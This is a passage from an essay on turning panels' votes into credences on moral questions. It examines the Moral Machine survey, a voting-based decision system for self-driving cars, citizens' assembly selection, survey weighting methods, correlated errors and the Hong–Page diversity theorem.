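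The probability of zero is less damaging than it sounds. Suppose instead that all the voters share a single probability of being right, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Romaniega Sancho notes that the theorem's conclusion then has a probability of 1/2. Yet in both cases, a decision-maker with an even prior should keep a credence of 0.5 after the vote. The problem is her assumption that the voters are as likely to be misled as to be right, which makes their vote uninformative.

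Defenders of epistemic democracy, the view that democratic procedures are valuable partly because they tend to reach good decisions, can challenge that assumption. Someone who knows nothing about a question and guesses will be right half the time, and any knowledge should improve on that. A voter who is right only 30% of the time must be systematically misled, and that needs explaining. So unless a particular bias is known, voters' average chance of being right should be a little above 0.5, and the theorem doesn't require every voter to reach that level. Critics reply that such biases are known. The economist Bryan Caplan, for example, argues that voters' beliefs about economics are systematically mistaken. Telling biased voters to vote against their own opinions won't help, because, as Romaniega Sancho points out, people tend to overestimate how often they are right.

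Defenders can also argue that doubts about the panel are no reason for the decision-maker to trust her own judgement instead. If people in general are worse than chance on a moral question, she probably is too, unless she has reason to think she is an exception.

The defenders seem right that an average slightly above 0.5 is a more sensible starting point than exactly 0.5, but how far above matters a lot in practice. At an average of 0.501, it would take about 250,000 independent voters to match the 84% that 101 voters reach at 0.55. A decision-maker who has only a vague faith in people's moral sense should therefore let a panel of ordinary size move her credence only a little.

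### Equal votes and unequal influence

Giving each panel member one vote doesn't give everyone in the population an equal say. In the running example, group A has about 2.4 times as many votes per person as B or C, because its members were more likely to vote.

May's conditions don't address this. Anonymity means that two judges can swap ballots without changing the result, but it doesn't cover people who never received a ballot or ignored theirs. So the fairness defence covers only the people who voted. An organiser who wants fairness to the whole population has to recruit differently or correct the weights afterwards. The epistemic defence doesn't require a representative panel, since 100 judges from group A would be as useful as any other 100 equally reliable judges, as long as their errors were independent.

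### The Moral Machine experiment

The Moral Machine, an online survey about self-driving cars with failed brakes, is the largest volunteer panel on a moral question. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues launched the website in June 2016 as a "serious game" and relied on it to go viral (*The Moral Machine experiment*, 2018). It eventually ran in ten languages, and over 2.3 million people from 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions.

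Each session had 13 dilemmas. Twelve tested preferences between men and women, young and old, fit and unfit, high and low social status, humans and pets, and more and fewer lives, with two dilemmas for each preference. The last was completely random. The program also varied whether the car had to swerve, whether it carried one of the groups, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. There were about 26 million possible dilemmas even without the random ones. Users saw pictures of both outcomes and clicked on the one they preferred.

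For each preference, the team calculated how much more likely users were to spare one kind of character than the other, averaged over everything else in the dilemma. The difference was 0.49 for the young over the old. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists the rest, including 0.58 for humans over pets, 0.51 for more lives over fewer and 0.12 for women over men.

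Awad and colleagues acknowledged that their sample was self-selected and might not match the make-up of any country. They thought it was probably close to the internet-connected, tech-savvy people most interested in driverless cars. Recruiting representative samples in so many countries would have been extremely difficult, so they looked for signs of distortion in several ways:

- They compared groups within the 492,921 people who had filled in an optional survey about age, gender, education, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics reversed the direction of any preference.
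- They sorted 130 countries by their answers and got three clusters, broadly Western, Eastern and Southern, which roughly matched an existing map of cultures. The clusters stayed the same when the team used only people who had relied on the pictures and not read the descriptions.
- They found that facts about countries, such as economic inequality, predicted how people there answered. Countries that were culturally more distant from the US also tended to answer more differently from it, with a correlation of 0.49.
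- They ran a post-stratification analysis, which reweights a sample to match a population's known make-up.

The comparison of groups is partly reassuring, because if men and women both favour an option, changing the ratio of men to women can't make it lose. In the running example, the groups lean in opposite directions, so changing the ratio can change the winner. But only about a fifth of participants filled in the survey, partly because the team didn't add it until October 2016, so the comparison depends on people who volunteered for the survey as well as the experiment. Changing the ratio can also change the size of a preference without changing its direction, and an organiser who wants credences, not just a winner, needs to know the size. Men were 0.06 less inclined than women to spare female characters, which is a large difference when the overall preference is 0.12.

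The comparisons between countries show that the answers weren't just noise, but they can't rule out a skew that is similar everywhere. If the respondents in every country were all tech-savvy, the differences between countries could look much the same. Awad and colleagues said policymakers shouldn't treat the data as the final word on what societies prefer, and hoped governments would hold more inclusive consultations.

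### From a survey to a voting system

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people on the same website to build a system that makes decisions. They argued that because ethicists have not agreed on the true moral principles, a machine could instead follow society's aggregated opinions, at least where no technical or legal rule settled the matter.

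The system describes each outcome with 23 numbers, such as how many girls or doctors would die and whether they were crossing legally. It assumes that each voter gives each of these numbers a fixed weight, and that the probability that voter $i$ prefers outcome $x$ to outcome $z$ is

$$P_i(x \text{ over } z) = \Phi\big(\beta_i \cdot (x - z)\big)$$

Here $\beta_i$ is the voter's list of weights and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a large positive number into a probability near 1 and a large negative one into a probability near 0. Noothigattu and colleagues estimated the weights that best fitted each person's choices, then took the plain average of all 1.3 million lists. A car facing a dilemma would score each outcome with the averaged weights and pick the one with the highest score. The averaging has to happen in advance because a car has no time to run a million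 models before a crash.

They also proved a result that resembles May's but covers any number of options. If the averaged model describes society's preferences, the option with the highest score is a winner under every voting rule that is anonymous, neutral and monotonic (extra support never hurts an option). This is convenient because common voting rules can disagree about the winner when there are more than two options. But the result applies only after the averaging, which doesn't give every voter the same influence.

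Suppose three voters compare two outcomes that are identical except that the first has one more unit of some feature, and they give that feature weights of +1, +1 and −3. According to the model, the first two voters each prefer the first outcome with probability 0.84, and the third almost never does. The average of the three probabilities is 0.56, but the average weight is −1/3, so the system picks the second outcome. The third voter wins because her choices fit a large weight, which in this model means they are very consistent.

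Such reversals seem to be rare. Noothigattu and colleagues compared their system's choices in 3,000 test cases with the results of applying a standard voting rule to a sample from the individual models. The two agreed 98.2% of the time when there were two options and 95.1% when there were ten. These figures measure how faithfully the averaged model reproduces the voters' models, not whether those models describe the voters well or whether the voters were right.

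The models may be unreliable because the average voter made only about 14 choices, which is very few for estimating 23 weights. In a simulation with only 10 features, models based on 30 choices per voter picked the right winner 84.3% of the time. Noothigattu and colleagues accepted that 14 choices might not be enough, and that some users might be poorly informed or careless, but they expected much of the noise to cancel out. Errors that most users share would not cancel out, however many users took part.

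The team used people's votes without correcting for who had visited the website. The number of respondents per country ranged from 101 to 448,125 across the 130 countries that Awad and colleagues compared. The system therefore follows what its designers call society's view only if society consists of the people who played.

Averaging also discards information that a decision-maker under moral uncertainty would want. The individual models could supply a vote share for each outcome, but the car receives only the averaged weights and chooses the outcome with the highest score. It behaves the same way whether 51% or 99% of voters would agree, and it cannot be cautious when a minority thinks something terrible is at stake.

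Some of the same researchers also applied this approach to 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. The voters were a few dozen people with a stake in the results, including donors, recipient organisations, volunteers and staff. Many answered up to 100 questions, and Noothigattu and colleagues report that the resulting models predicted people's choices with roughly 90% accuracy. This panel was far smaller than the earlier one, but its members knew the subject and the organisers knew who they were.

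### Later criticism

The most damaging evidence concerns the ballot. Users of the Moral Machine had to choose which group would die and could not ask the car to ignore age or sex. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked people in the US and UK how designers should program the cars, and gave some of them the extra option of treating both groups equally. As Paulo and colleagues point out, the first wording of that option didn't mention killing, so people may have thought that it would save everyone. A second study in the US corrected this:

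| Percentage who chose to | No equality option | Equality option, first wording | Equality option, corrected wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save children over elderly people | 96.1% | 22.2% | 38.8% |
| Save more lives over fewer | 99.6% | 60.0% | 81.6% |

With the corrected wording, 61.1% of respondents wanted the car to treat children and elderly people equally. An organiser who used the forced choices as credences would have put 0.96 on favouring children and zero on equal treatment, the view most people held. No system of weights could have fixed this, because the forced choices gave nobody a way to vote for equal treatment.

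Awad and his co-authors replied with unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After each session, users could move sliders to correct the website's summary of their preferences, and the middle of a slider meant equal treatment. Of the 585,531 people offered the sliders, more than 99% moved at least one, but the strong preferences, including the one for the young, remained strong. Paulo and colleagues suggest that users may have been reluctant to contradict the choices they had just made. They also note that "equality" could mean either ignoring personal characteristics or choosing at random, and a random choice would often kill the larger group. The size of the preference for equality is therefore uncertain, but the forced choices clearly exaggerated support for saving the young.

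Other critics object to how people use the results. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) warns that researchers who judge an algorithm by how closely it matches the survey are using survey data as a proxy for moral facts. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) observes that Noothigattu and colleagues called their system's decisions "credible" without claiming that they were ethical. The philosopher John Harris called the whole experiment useless and compared it to deciding whether the world is flat by asking people what they would like the answer to be.

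Paulo and colleagues think Harris goes too far. Majorities can be wrong, but that doesn't mean they usually are, and moral philosophers can be wrong too. Jean-François Bonnefon, who helped design the experiment, has also said it was never meant to settle what cars should do by polling people. Paulo and colleagues still accept that a majority's verdict is suspect when it is directed against an identifiable minority. They imagine a population that is 70% elderly and votes to save the elderly over the young. Such a vote could give each person exactly one vote and meet all of May's conditions.

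## Weighting votes to match a population

When an organiser counts every volunteer once, the groups that volunteer most have the most influence. She can correct this by controlling who joins the panel or by weighting the votes afterwards. Either way, she is trying to match a reference population, the one the panel is supposed to represent. Matching matters most when the votes show what a community believes or carry its authority, and less when they are evidence about moral truth.

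### Drawing the panel by lot

In the simplest lottery for an assembly, everyone in the population has the same chance of a seat. Spada and Peixoto trace this kind of assembly to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who in 1970 suggested choosing members with the sampling methods used in opinion surveys.

A random panel matches the population only on average. If group C makes up 10% of the population, a panel of 100 should have ten judges from C, but about one panel in 17 will have five or fewer. A stratified lottery avoids this by drawing a fixed number of judges from each group, in proportion to its size. In the running example, it would always produce 70 judges from A, 20 from B and 10 from C. If they voted as their groups do, V would get 42 + 8 + 2 = 52 votes.

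Organisers of citizens' assemblies invite thousands of people at random to discuss a policy question, then draw the panel from those who volunteer. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) reports that typically only 2–5% of people respond, and that graduates are more likely to accept than others. Organisers therefore set quotas, which are upper and lower limits on how many panel members may have each characteristic. Climate Assembly UK filled 110 seats from 1,727 volunteers, according to Scientific American's *Citizens' Assemblies Are Upgrading Democracy*. About 80% of the UK population lives in urban areas, so the organisers reserved 88 seats for urban residents and 22 for rural ones, and set similar quotas for six other criteria.

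Quotas usually give volunteers unequal chances. Suppose the organiser in the running example can draw only from her 100 volunteers. The largest panel with the population's proportions has 50 judges: 35 from A, 10 from B and 5 from C. Every volunteer from B and C gets a seat, but a volunteer from A has a 41% chance. That isn't obviously unfair, because people in A were more likely to volunteer, and the average member of each group has the same chance of serving.

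With quotas on many characteristics at once, some volunteers may have almost no chance of being selected. In one pool of 321 volunteers for 30 seats, Flanigan and colleagues found that a widely used algorithm gave at least one person a chance of 0.03% or less, when the average was 9.3%. People with several over-represented characteristics had the lowest chances. The team's own algorithm, Leximin, makes the lowest chance as high as the quotas allow, which was 4.7% for that pool.

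De Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, point out that Leximin and similar algorithms choose among only a few possible panels, so whether one volunteer gets a seat can depend heavily on whether another does. They propose choosing at random from all the panels that meet the quotas. This is equivalent to drawing names at random until a panel fits, but their algorithm is much faster. The volunteers' individual chances are less equal than under Leximin. But when they dropped one category of quotas, such as age, their panels were more likely than Leximin's to meet the missing quotas by chance. This is useful for moral questions, because an organiser can set quotas for age and education but may not know which characteristic divides people on the question.

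### Weighting the votes afterwards

An organiser who already has the votes can use post-stratification. She sorts the judges into groups that don't overlap and that together cover the whole population. Each judge in group $g$ then gets the weight

$$w_g = \frac{\text{group's share of the population}}{\text{group's share of the panel}}$$

A stratified lottery requires her to know everyone's group in advance. Kolenikov (2016) explains in *Post-stratification or non-response adjustment?* that post-stratification can instead use what people report about themselves in the survey.

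In the running example, the weights are 0.70/0.85 = 0.82 for A, 0.20/0.10 = 2 for B and 0.10/0.05 = 2 for C. Equal group weighting gives each group a third of the total weight, whatever its size, so 1/3 replaces the population share in the formula.

| Group | Votes for V | Population weight | Weighted votes for V | Equal group weight | Weighted votes for V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51 of 85 | 0.82 | 42 | 0.39 | 20 |
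| B | 4 of 10 | 2 | 8 | 3.33 | 13.3 |
| C | 1 of 5 | 2 | 2 | 6.67 | 6.7 |
| Total | 56 of 100 | | 52 | | 40 |

Population weighting lowers the credence in V from 0.56 to 0.52. The policy is then worth +0.4 instead of +1.2, and it still passes. Equal group weighting lowers the credence to 0.40, which makes the policy worth −2, so the decision-maker should reject it.

Post-stratification needs the population share of every group, and these figures are hard to find when the groups combine several characteristics. A census table may give the number of graduates and the number of people over 50, but not the number of graduates over 50. Raking needs only the separate totals. Battaglia, Hoaglin and Frankel (2009), in *Practical Considerations in Raking Survey Data*, compare it to smoothing a garden plot by working a rake back and forth in two directions. The steps are:

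1. Weight the judges so that the first characteristic matches the population.
2. Adjust those weights so that the second characteristic matches, which usually disturbs the first.
3. Do the same for any other characteristics, then go back to the first.
4. Stop when every total is close enough to the population's.

Suppose a panel of 100 has 60 graduates and 60 people under 50, but the population is 30% graduates and 50% under 50. The table shows the total weight of each kind of judge:

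| | Graduates under 50 | Graduates 50 and over | Non-graduates under 50 | Non-graduates 50 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original panel | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| After matching education | 20 | 10 | 35 | 35 |
| After matching age | 18.2 | 11.1 | 31.8 | 38.9 |
| After matching education again | 18.6 | 11.4 | 31.5 | 38.5 |

By the last row, people under 50 have 50.1% of the weight, so both characteristics nearly match the population. But raking keeps the panel's relationship between age and education. If young graduates are 22% of the population, they still get only 18.6% of the weight. Quotas have the same weakness. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) notes that a panel can have the right number of women and the right number of young people but still have too few young women.

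### The cost of unequal weights

Unequal weights make a panel less informative, because the result depends more on a few people. The statistician Leslie Kish's formula, which R Documentation's *Effective Sample Size and Weighting Efficiency* describes as a frequently used measure of this loss, gives the effective number of judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

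This is the number of independent, equally weighted judges who would provide as much information as the actual panel. Under both weightings in the example, the weights sum to 100, so the top of the fraction is 10,000. Under population weighting, the squared weights sum to about 58 for A, 40 for B and 20 for C, which gives 10,000/118, or about 85 judges. Under equal group weighting, they sum to about 13 for A, 111 for B and 222 for C, which gives 10,000/346, or about 29 judges. The five judges in C account for nearly two-thirds of the 346.

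A vote share from 29 judges typically differs from the population's by about 9 percentage points, and one from 85 judges by about 5. Even the smaller error is larger than the gap between the population-weighted credence of 0.52 and the break-even credence of 0.5. If the one judge in C who favours V switched to W, the population-weighted credence would fall to exactly 0.5 and the policy would be worth nothing. Under equal group weighting, two judges in C switching from W to V would raise the credence from 0.40 to 0.53 and reverse the decision.

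Kish's formula is only an approximation. Valliant, Dever and Kreuter, in *deffK*, note that it assumes opinions vary equally within every group, and that it is the wrong measure where unequal weights are more efficient than equal ones. The formula also treats the judges as independent, so it doesn't count any information lost when they make the same mistakes.

Throwing out 50 judges from A would give the same credence as population weighting, 0.52, but would base it on only 50 judges instead of an effective 85. A stratified lottery with enough volunteers from every group would do better than either method, since all 100 judges would count equally. An organiser should therefore recruit as representative a panel as she can and use weights to correct any remaining imbalance.

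She can also trim the weights by capping the largest or raising the smallest. If she caps C's weight at 4 under equal group weighting, the effective number of judges rises from 29 to about 37, but the credence moves from 0.40 to 0.43 because C now has less than a third of the influence. Battaglia and colleagues say trimming is worthwhile when it reduces random error by more than it increases bias. In a moral survey, trimming also partly undoes the decision about fairness that produced the weights.

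### Which population, and which groups?

People often call a panel representative without saying what it represents. Suppose groups A, B and C make up 70%, 20% and 10% of a country but 20%, 30% and 50% of the world. If the organiser weights the same 100 votes to match the world, the credence in V falls to 0.34 and the policy is worth −3.2. Each judge from C now has a weight of 10, and the effective number of judges is about 17. Five members of C who live in this country also probably cannot represent half the world.

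In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that people should have power over a decision in proportion to their stakes in it, meaning how much the options affect their interests. This principle offers a way to choose the population. Residents should settle a local matter, and a nation should settle a national one. Since many issues now have worldwide consequences, they think the principle also calls for some kind of world government. The principle suits votes that decide what to do. But if a hospital only wants to know what its patients believe, the reference population is its patients, even if a policy also affects other people.

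The organiser then has to choose the categories. Battaglia and colleagues recommend characteristics that are related to people's answers and to whether they respond. They add that researchers may also weight on a characteristic related to neither, such as gender, because a sample with the wrong ratio of men to women looks unrepresentative. That may help the public trust a panel, but it won't make the credence much more accurate. Whether demographic categories predict moral views well enough to be useful is a separate question.

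Combining categories soon produces more groups than judges. Two genders, four age bands, three levels of education and ten regions make 240 groups, so a panel of 100 would leave most of them empty, and weighting can't represent a group with no votes. Kolenikov thinks that crossing more than two characteristics is too ambitious for most surveys unless they have thousands of respondents. He recommends at least 50 respondents in every group, which only A would have in the running example. Battaglia and colleagues suggest considering whether to merge categories that hold less than about 2% of the sample or the population. Merging makes the weights steadier, but the weight of a small group with an unusual moral view may then depend on how many people in the merged category disagree with it.

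Merging or splitting groups always matters under equal group weighting unless the groups happen to vote in a way that cancels the change. If the organiser merges B and C, the new group has 5 votes for V out of 15, and the credence rises from 0.40 to 0.47. If she instead splits A into five regions that each give V 60% support, there are seven groups. The credence is now

$$\frac{5 \times 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2}{7} = 0.51$$

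and the policy passes, although nobody has changed their mind. Somebody who wanted the policy could therefore get it by redrawing the groups. There are many ways to divide people by religion, region or ethnicity, and equal group weighting needs an argument for choosing one of them.

Population weighting is less sensitive to how the categories are drawn. Merging B and C leaves the credence at 0.52 because both already had a weight of 2. Splitting A into five regions also leaves it unchanged if each region's share of A's judges matches its share of A's population. But a split can change the result if it reveals an imbalance within a category. Suppose half of A lives in towns and half in the country, but the 85 judges from A include 60 town-dwellers, of whom 42 favour V, and 25 country-dwellers, of whom nine do. Weighting the two halves equally corrects for the excess of town-dwellers and lowers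 the credence to 0.47, so the policy fails.

### Should small groups get extra weight?

Equal group weighting gives each person in C seven times as much influence as each person in A. One reason for such weighting is to protect small groups from permanent defeat. Under population weighting, a view that 72% of A favours gets more than half the vote even if everyone in B and C rejects it. Coyne observes that people have more reason to accept majority rule when they vote on many issues and can expect to win some of them. A group that always loses doesn't have that reason. He says weighting by group membership may be appropriate when a majority and a minority have very different preferences.

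This argument is stronger for elections than for credences. A minority that loses every election gets nothing, but a view with a credence of 0.3 still affects expected choiceworthiness, and it determines the choice whenever the stakes are more than 7/3 times as high on that view as on the view with a credence of 0.7.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle provides another reason for extra weight, since a small group sometimes has much more to lose. Suppose a town votes on replacing a flight of steps with a ramp. Nine residents would each lose 1 unit of well-being through higher taxes, and a tenth, who uses a wheelchair, would gain 12. With equal votes the ramp loses 9–1. If each vote counts in proportion to the voter's stake, it wins 12–9. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove a general version of this. Let $I_i(x)$ be how well option $x$ serves person $i$'s interests, and let $f$ be a function that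 can give extra importance to people who are badly off. In a choice between $x$ and $y$, each voter gets the weight

$$|f(I_i(x)) - f(I_i(y))|$$

If everyone votes for the option that serves her better, $x$ wins exactly when the gains from choosing it exceed the losses, both measured by $f$, so the weighted majority always picks the option with the larger total. The organiser still needs a vote because the weights measure how much each person has at stake, but not which option she prefers. *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates* (Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang, 2023) shows that the winner of an election can be worse than the best candidate by any amount if nothing is known about voters' stakes, but that weighting votes by stakes can limit this gap.

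Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, also defend weighting votes by stakes, but because they think people should have control over their own lives. They imagine three people voting on three proposals. Each proposal matters enormously to one person, who supports it, and slightly to the other two, who oppose it. With equal votes, all three proposals fail and everyone loses on the matter they care about most, whereas weighting by stakes lets all three pass. One objection is that the rich would get more votes because they own more. Angell and Huseby reply that losing a large investment may affect a billionaire's interests less than losing a traditional way of life affects a poor person's, although they accept that some rich people would sometimes have more influence.

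These arguments concern people who vote for their own interests, whereas a judge votes on whether V is true. Having a lot to lose doesn't make her more likely to be right. If V gives weight to her well-being, the policy's value under V already includes her loss, and increasing her vote would count it twice. Brighouse and Fleurbaey treat voters who have the same interests and differ only in what they know as a different case. Weighting by stakes is therefore more plausible when votes carry authority than when they are evidence about moral truth. It also doesn't support extra weight for every small group, because stakes vary from decision to decision and some small groups have little at stake.

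The main objection to extra weight is that it gives people unequal power. Marmor (2005), in *Authority, Equality and Democracy*, argues that political fairness requires power to be distributed equally. *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* quotes the philosophers Niko Kolodny and Elizabeth Anderson in favour of an equal say, but argues that giving more votes to people with more at stake need not create a hierarchy. That reply seems right when the extra votes go to different people on different issues. It doesn't defend equal group weighting, which gives the same people extra influence every time.

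Group weights also treat the members of a group as interchangeable. One of the five judges from C favours V, so when the organiser raises C's weight, four-fifths of the increase goes to W. A measure meant to protect people in C therefore reduces the influence over the result of those who favour V.

Two compromises try to give minorities some extra influence without making all groups equal:

- **Square-root weights.** Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2015), in *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, consider groups of different sizes that each send one delegate to a joint body. To give every individual the same influence, they find that a delegate's weight should be proportional to the square root of the group's size if people's preferences are independent and follow the same pattern in every group. In the running example such weights would give a credence of about 0.47. But Kurz and colleagues also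 find that disagreement along group lines quickly makes plain proportionality the fairer rule, and A, B and C do disagree in this way.
- **A penalty for leaving anyone far behind.** Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding Our Moral Values*, discuss choosing the compromise that minimises its total distance from everyone's values, after raising each distance to a power $p$. A larger $p$ gives more influence to people with unusual values. If we apply this to the 56–44 ballots, counting V as 1 and W as 0, the best compromise is 1 when $p = 1$, 0.56 when $p = 2$, and close to 0.5 when $p$ is very large. At that extreme it stays close to 0.5 even if only one judge in 100 dissents.

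Abia Alonso and colleagues suggest a middling $p$ for participatory budgets, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. Only about 6.5% of Paris residents voted in 2023. Alonso and colleagues cite research showing that low turnout benefits wealthier citizens, and they hope a middling $p$ would partly restore the influence of people on low incomes. But raising $p$ helps people with unusual values, and those people might be rich. Weighting votes to match the population's income distribution would address unequal turnout more directly.

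### People who did not volunteer

Weighting assumes that a group's volunteers think like the rest of the group. Suppose 5% of people in A are willing to volunteer and 60% of them favour V, but only 55% of the rest of A do. Then about 55% of the whole group favours V. The true share for the population is 0.49, so the policy should fail. The population-weighted credence remains 0.52, because the weights depend on how many people from A volunteered, not on how they differ from the rest of the group. Recruiting another thousand volunteers in the same way would reduce the random error but not this error.

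Kolenikov shows the same problem in a made-up survey of university alumni in which women respond more often than men. Among those who took a bachelor's degree in 2007, men made up 48% of the original sample but only 37% of respondents. Weighting by year and degree made the total for these graduates exactly right but left them 37% male, because they all got the same weight. When he also adjusted for gender, the figure rose to 44%. He could do that because the sample included everyone's gender, even for nonrespondents, whereas an organiser has no record of the moral views of people who ignored her invitation.

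Experience with online polls is discouraging. Pew Research Center's *Weighting Online Opt In Samples* (2018) warns that samples of volunteers may still not resemble the population after weighting. It also cites two studies in which weighting by demographics often reduced bias only slightly and sometimes made it worse. Of nine volunteer samples in an earlier Pew study, the most accurate used a more complex method and additional characteristics, including party, ideology and frequency of internet use.

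An organiser could follow that example and weight her judges by their political or moral outlook. Climate Assembly UK similarly used people's views on climate change as one of its seven selection criteria. But she would need a reliable outside estimate of how common each outlook is. If she already had one for V and W, she wouldn't need a panel to find out what the population thinks, though she might still want to know what people would think after discussion.

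Otherwise she has to recruit reluctant people or find out how they differ. In *Representative personalities*, Bechtold and Gangl et al. (2024) argue that organisers need to actively engage a broad range of citizens as well as reach them. In *The Good Council*, Disslbacher et al. (2025) used a field experiment with three groups to separate the effects of joining an assembly about wealth and taxation from differences in who chose to join. An organiser who can do neither should at least allow for a possible difference. If the people who didn't volunteer could differ from the volunteers by five percentage points in either direction, the population's true support for V could be from about 0.47 to 0.57, and the policy could be worth from about −0.6 to +1.4.

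## Diversity, shared errors and demographic categories

A panel that matches the population may be fairer than a panel of volunteers, but it isn't necessarily more accurate. The main reason to expect variety to improve accuracy is that similar people make similar mistakes. If 100 judges grew up in the same town and read the same newspaper, they will tend to go wrong on the same questions. A decision-maker may then learn little more from all 100 than from a few of them.

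### Judges who err together

Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect. For $n$ equally weighted judges whose errors have an average correlation of $r$, it is

$$1 + (n-1)\,r$$

If $r$ is 0, one judge's mistake says nothing about whether another judge is mistaken. If $r$ is 1, they are always right or wrong together. Dividing $n$ by the design effect gives the effective number of judges. (Kish's formula captures only the loss from unequal weights.)

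For 100 judges and $r = 0.1$, the design effect is 10.9, so the panel is equivalent to about 9 independent judges. With $r = 0.02$, it is equivalent to about 34. Recruiting more people soon helps very little, because the effective number of judges always stays below $1/r$, which is 10 when $r = 0.1$.

A modest shared influence can produce a correlation of 0.1 between judges' errors. Suppose each judge has a 32% chance of repeating the same newspaper's verdict and otherwise makes up her own mind, and the newspaper is as accurate as the judges. The correlation is then 0.1, and it falls to 0.02 if the chance of repeating the newspaper is 14%.

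Shared errors can greatly weaken the evidence from a vote. With an even prior and independent judges who are each right with probability 0.55, the 56–44 vote gave a credence in V of 0.92. A rough correction is to divide the logarithm of the odds by the design effect. For $r = 0.1$, this gives 2.41/10.9 = 0.22, which corresponds to a credence of about 0.56, and the policy's value drops from +8.3 to about +1. For $r = 0.02$, the credence is 0.69. The correction also removes the absurd certainty that came from a larger panel. With 560 votes to 440 and $r = 0.1$, the credence is still about 0.56. This matches the vote share only by coincidence. If the judges were right with probability 0.6, the corrected credence for the panel of 100 would be 0.61.

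This is only an approximation, because the right credence depends on how the judges came to share their errors. Suppose the decision-maker knows that the newspaper story is true, with a 32% chance of copying, but not which view the newspaper backed. If it had backed W, she would expect fewer than 40 votes for V, but V got 56, so the newspaper almost certainly backed V. She should then expect about 69 votes for V if V is true and about 62 if W is true. The actual 56 is closer to 62, which suggests that the judges who thought for themselves leaned towards W. Calculated exactly, her credence in V should be about 0.06. Few decision-makers will know this much about their judges, so the rough correction is useful mainly as protection against overconfidence.

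A more varied panel can help by lowering the average correlation. Suppose that errors have a correlation of 0.1 between judges from the same group and 0 between judges from different groups:

| Judges from A, B and C | Pairs of judges from the same group | Average correlation | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85, 10, 5 | 73% | 0.073 | 12 |
| 70, 20, 10 | 54% | 0.054 | 16 |
| 34, 33, 33 | 33% | 0.033 | 24 |

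The nearly even panel is worth twice as many judges as the volunteer panel, although its individual judges are no better. This advantage depends on the groups making different mistakes. If errors also have a correlation of 0.08 across groups, perhaps because everyone grew up with the same national prejudices, the advantage shrinks to less than one judge.

When the judges agree, the organiser can't easily tell whether they share a prejudice or have all recognised the truth. Measuring the correlation between their errors requires knowing which answers are wrong, and nobody has an answer key for contested moral questions.

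### Can diversity beat ability?

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, make a bolder claim: a randomly selected team can beat a team of the best individual performers. In their model, a problem has a finite number of possible solutions, one of which is the best. Each problem-solver is a fixed search rule that starts from one solution and moves to another that is at least as good, or stays put. The solvers take turns, each starting where the last one got stuck. The theorem assumes that:

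- every solver sometimes stops short of the best solution;
- at every other solution, at least one solver can find an improvement;
- one solver is better on average than all the others;
- running the same solver twice in a row achieves no more than running it once.

Under these assumptions, for some team and pool sizes, a randomly drawn team beats an equally large team of the best performers from a randomly drawn pool.

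Hong and Page also ran a simulation with 2,000 points in a circle, each with its own value. A solver has three step lengths between 1 and 20, tries them in turn and moves whenever the new point has a higher value. A group of ten solvers chosen at random from the 6,840 possible ones did better than a group of the ten best. The usual explanation is that the best solvers search in similar ways, so they get stuck in the same places. According to *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?*, random groups tend to be more varied than groups of experts only under certain conditions, such as when the problem has enough false peaks and many ways to search it.

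In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson argues that the theorem is wrong as stated, and trivial once corrected by assuming that no two solutions have the same value. To show why it is trivial, she imagines six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly select every solver at least once, and by assumption all six together always find the best solution. She then imagines throwing the die 10,000 times and keeping the fifty best performers. These will almost certainly be fifty copies of the single best solver, who sometimes gets stuck, so the varied team does better. Thompson concludes that the theorem doesn't apply to hiring, because an employer can't hire fifty copies of one applicant.

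Thompson objects that the simulation shows the value of randomness rather than diversity. Hong and Page's diversity measure compares two solvers position by position, so the step lengths 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 count as completely different. When Thompson built teams with the highest possible diversity score, they did worse than the median of 200 random teams.

*Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, a reply in defence of the theorem, calls Thompson's mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to its validity, but welcomes her discussion of randomness. Singer's *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) defends the diversity explanation and says that people need to be clearer about how they measure diversity. Thompson's data seem to support Singer. In the run she published, the ten best solvers had 10 of the 20 possible step lengths between them, whereas the ten random solvers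 had 19. A team with just ten step lengths can get the maximum score on the position-by-position measure, so this measure misses a kind of variety that probably matters.

Even if diversity explains the simulation, the result may not apply to other problems. Grim, Singer and colleagues, in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, found that the result depended on how random the landscape of solutions was, and warned against reading it too broadly. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, argue that the model is inadequate for weighing diversity against ability. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) changes the assumptions to make what it considers a fair comparison and derives the opposite theorem, that ability beats diversity. Results from experiments with people are also mixed. *When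 Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* describes one in which the prediction held when participants guessed the number of marbles in a jar, but not when the same people worked on an abstract statistical problem.

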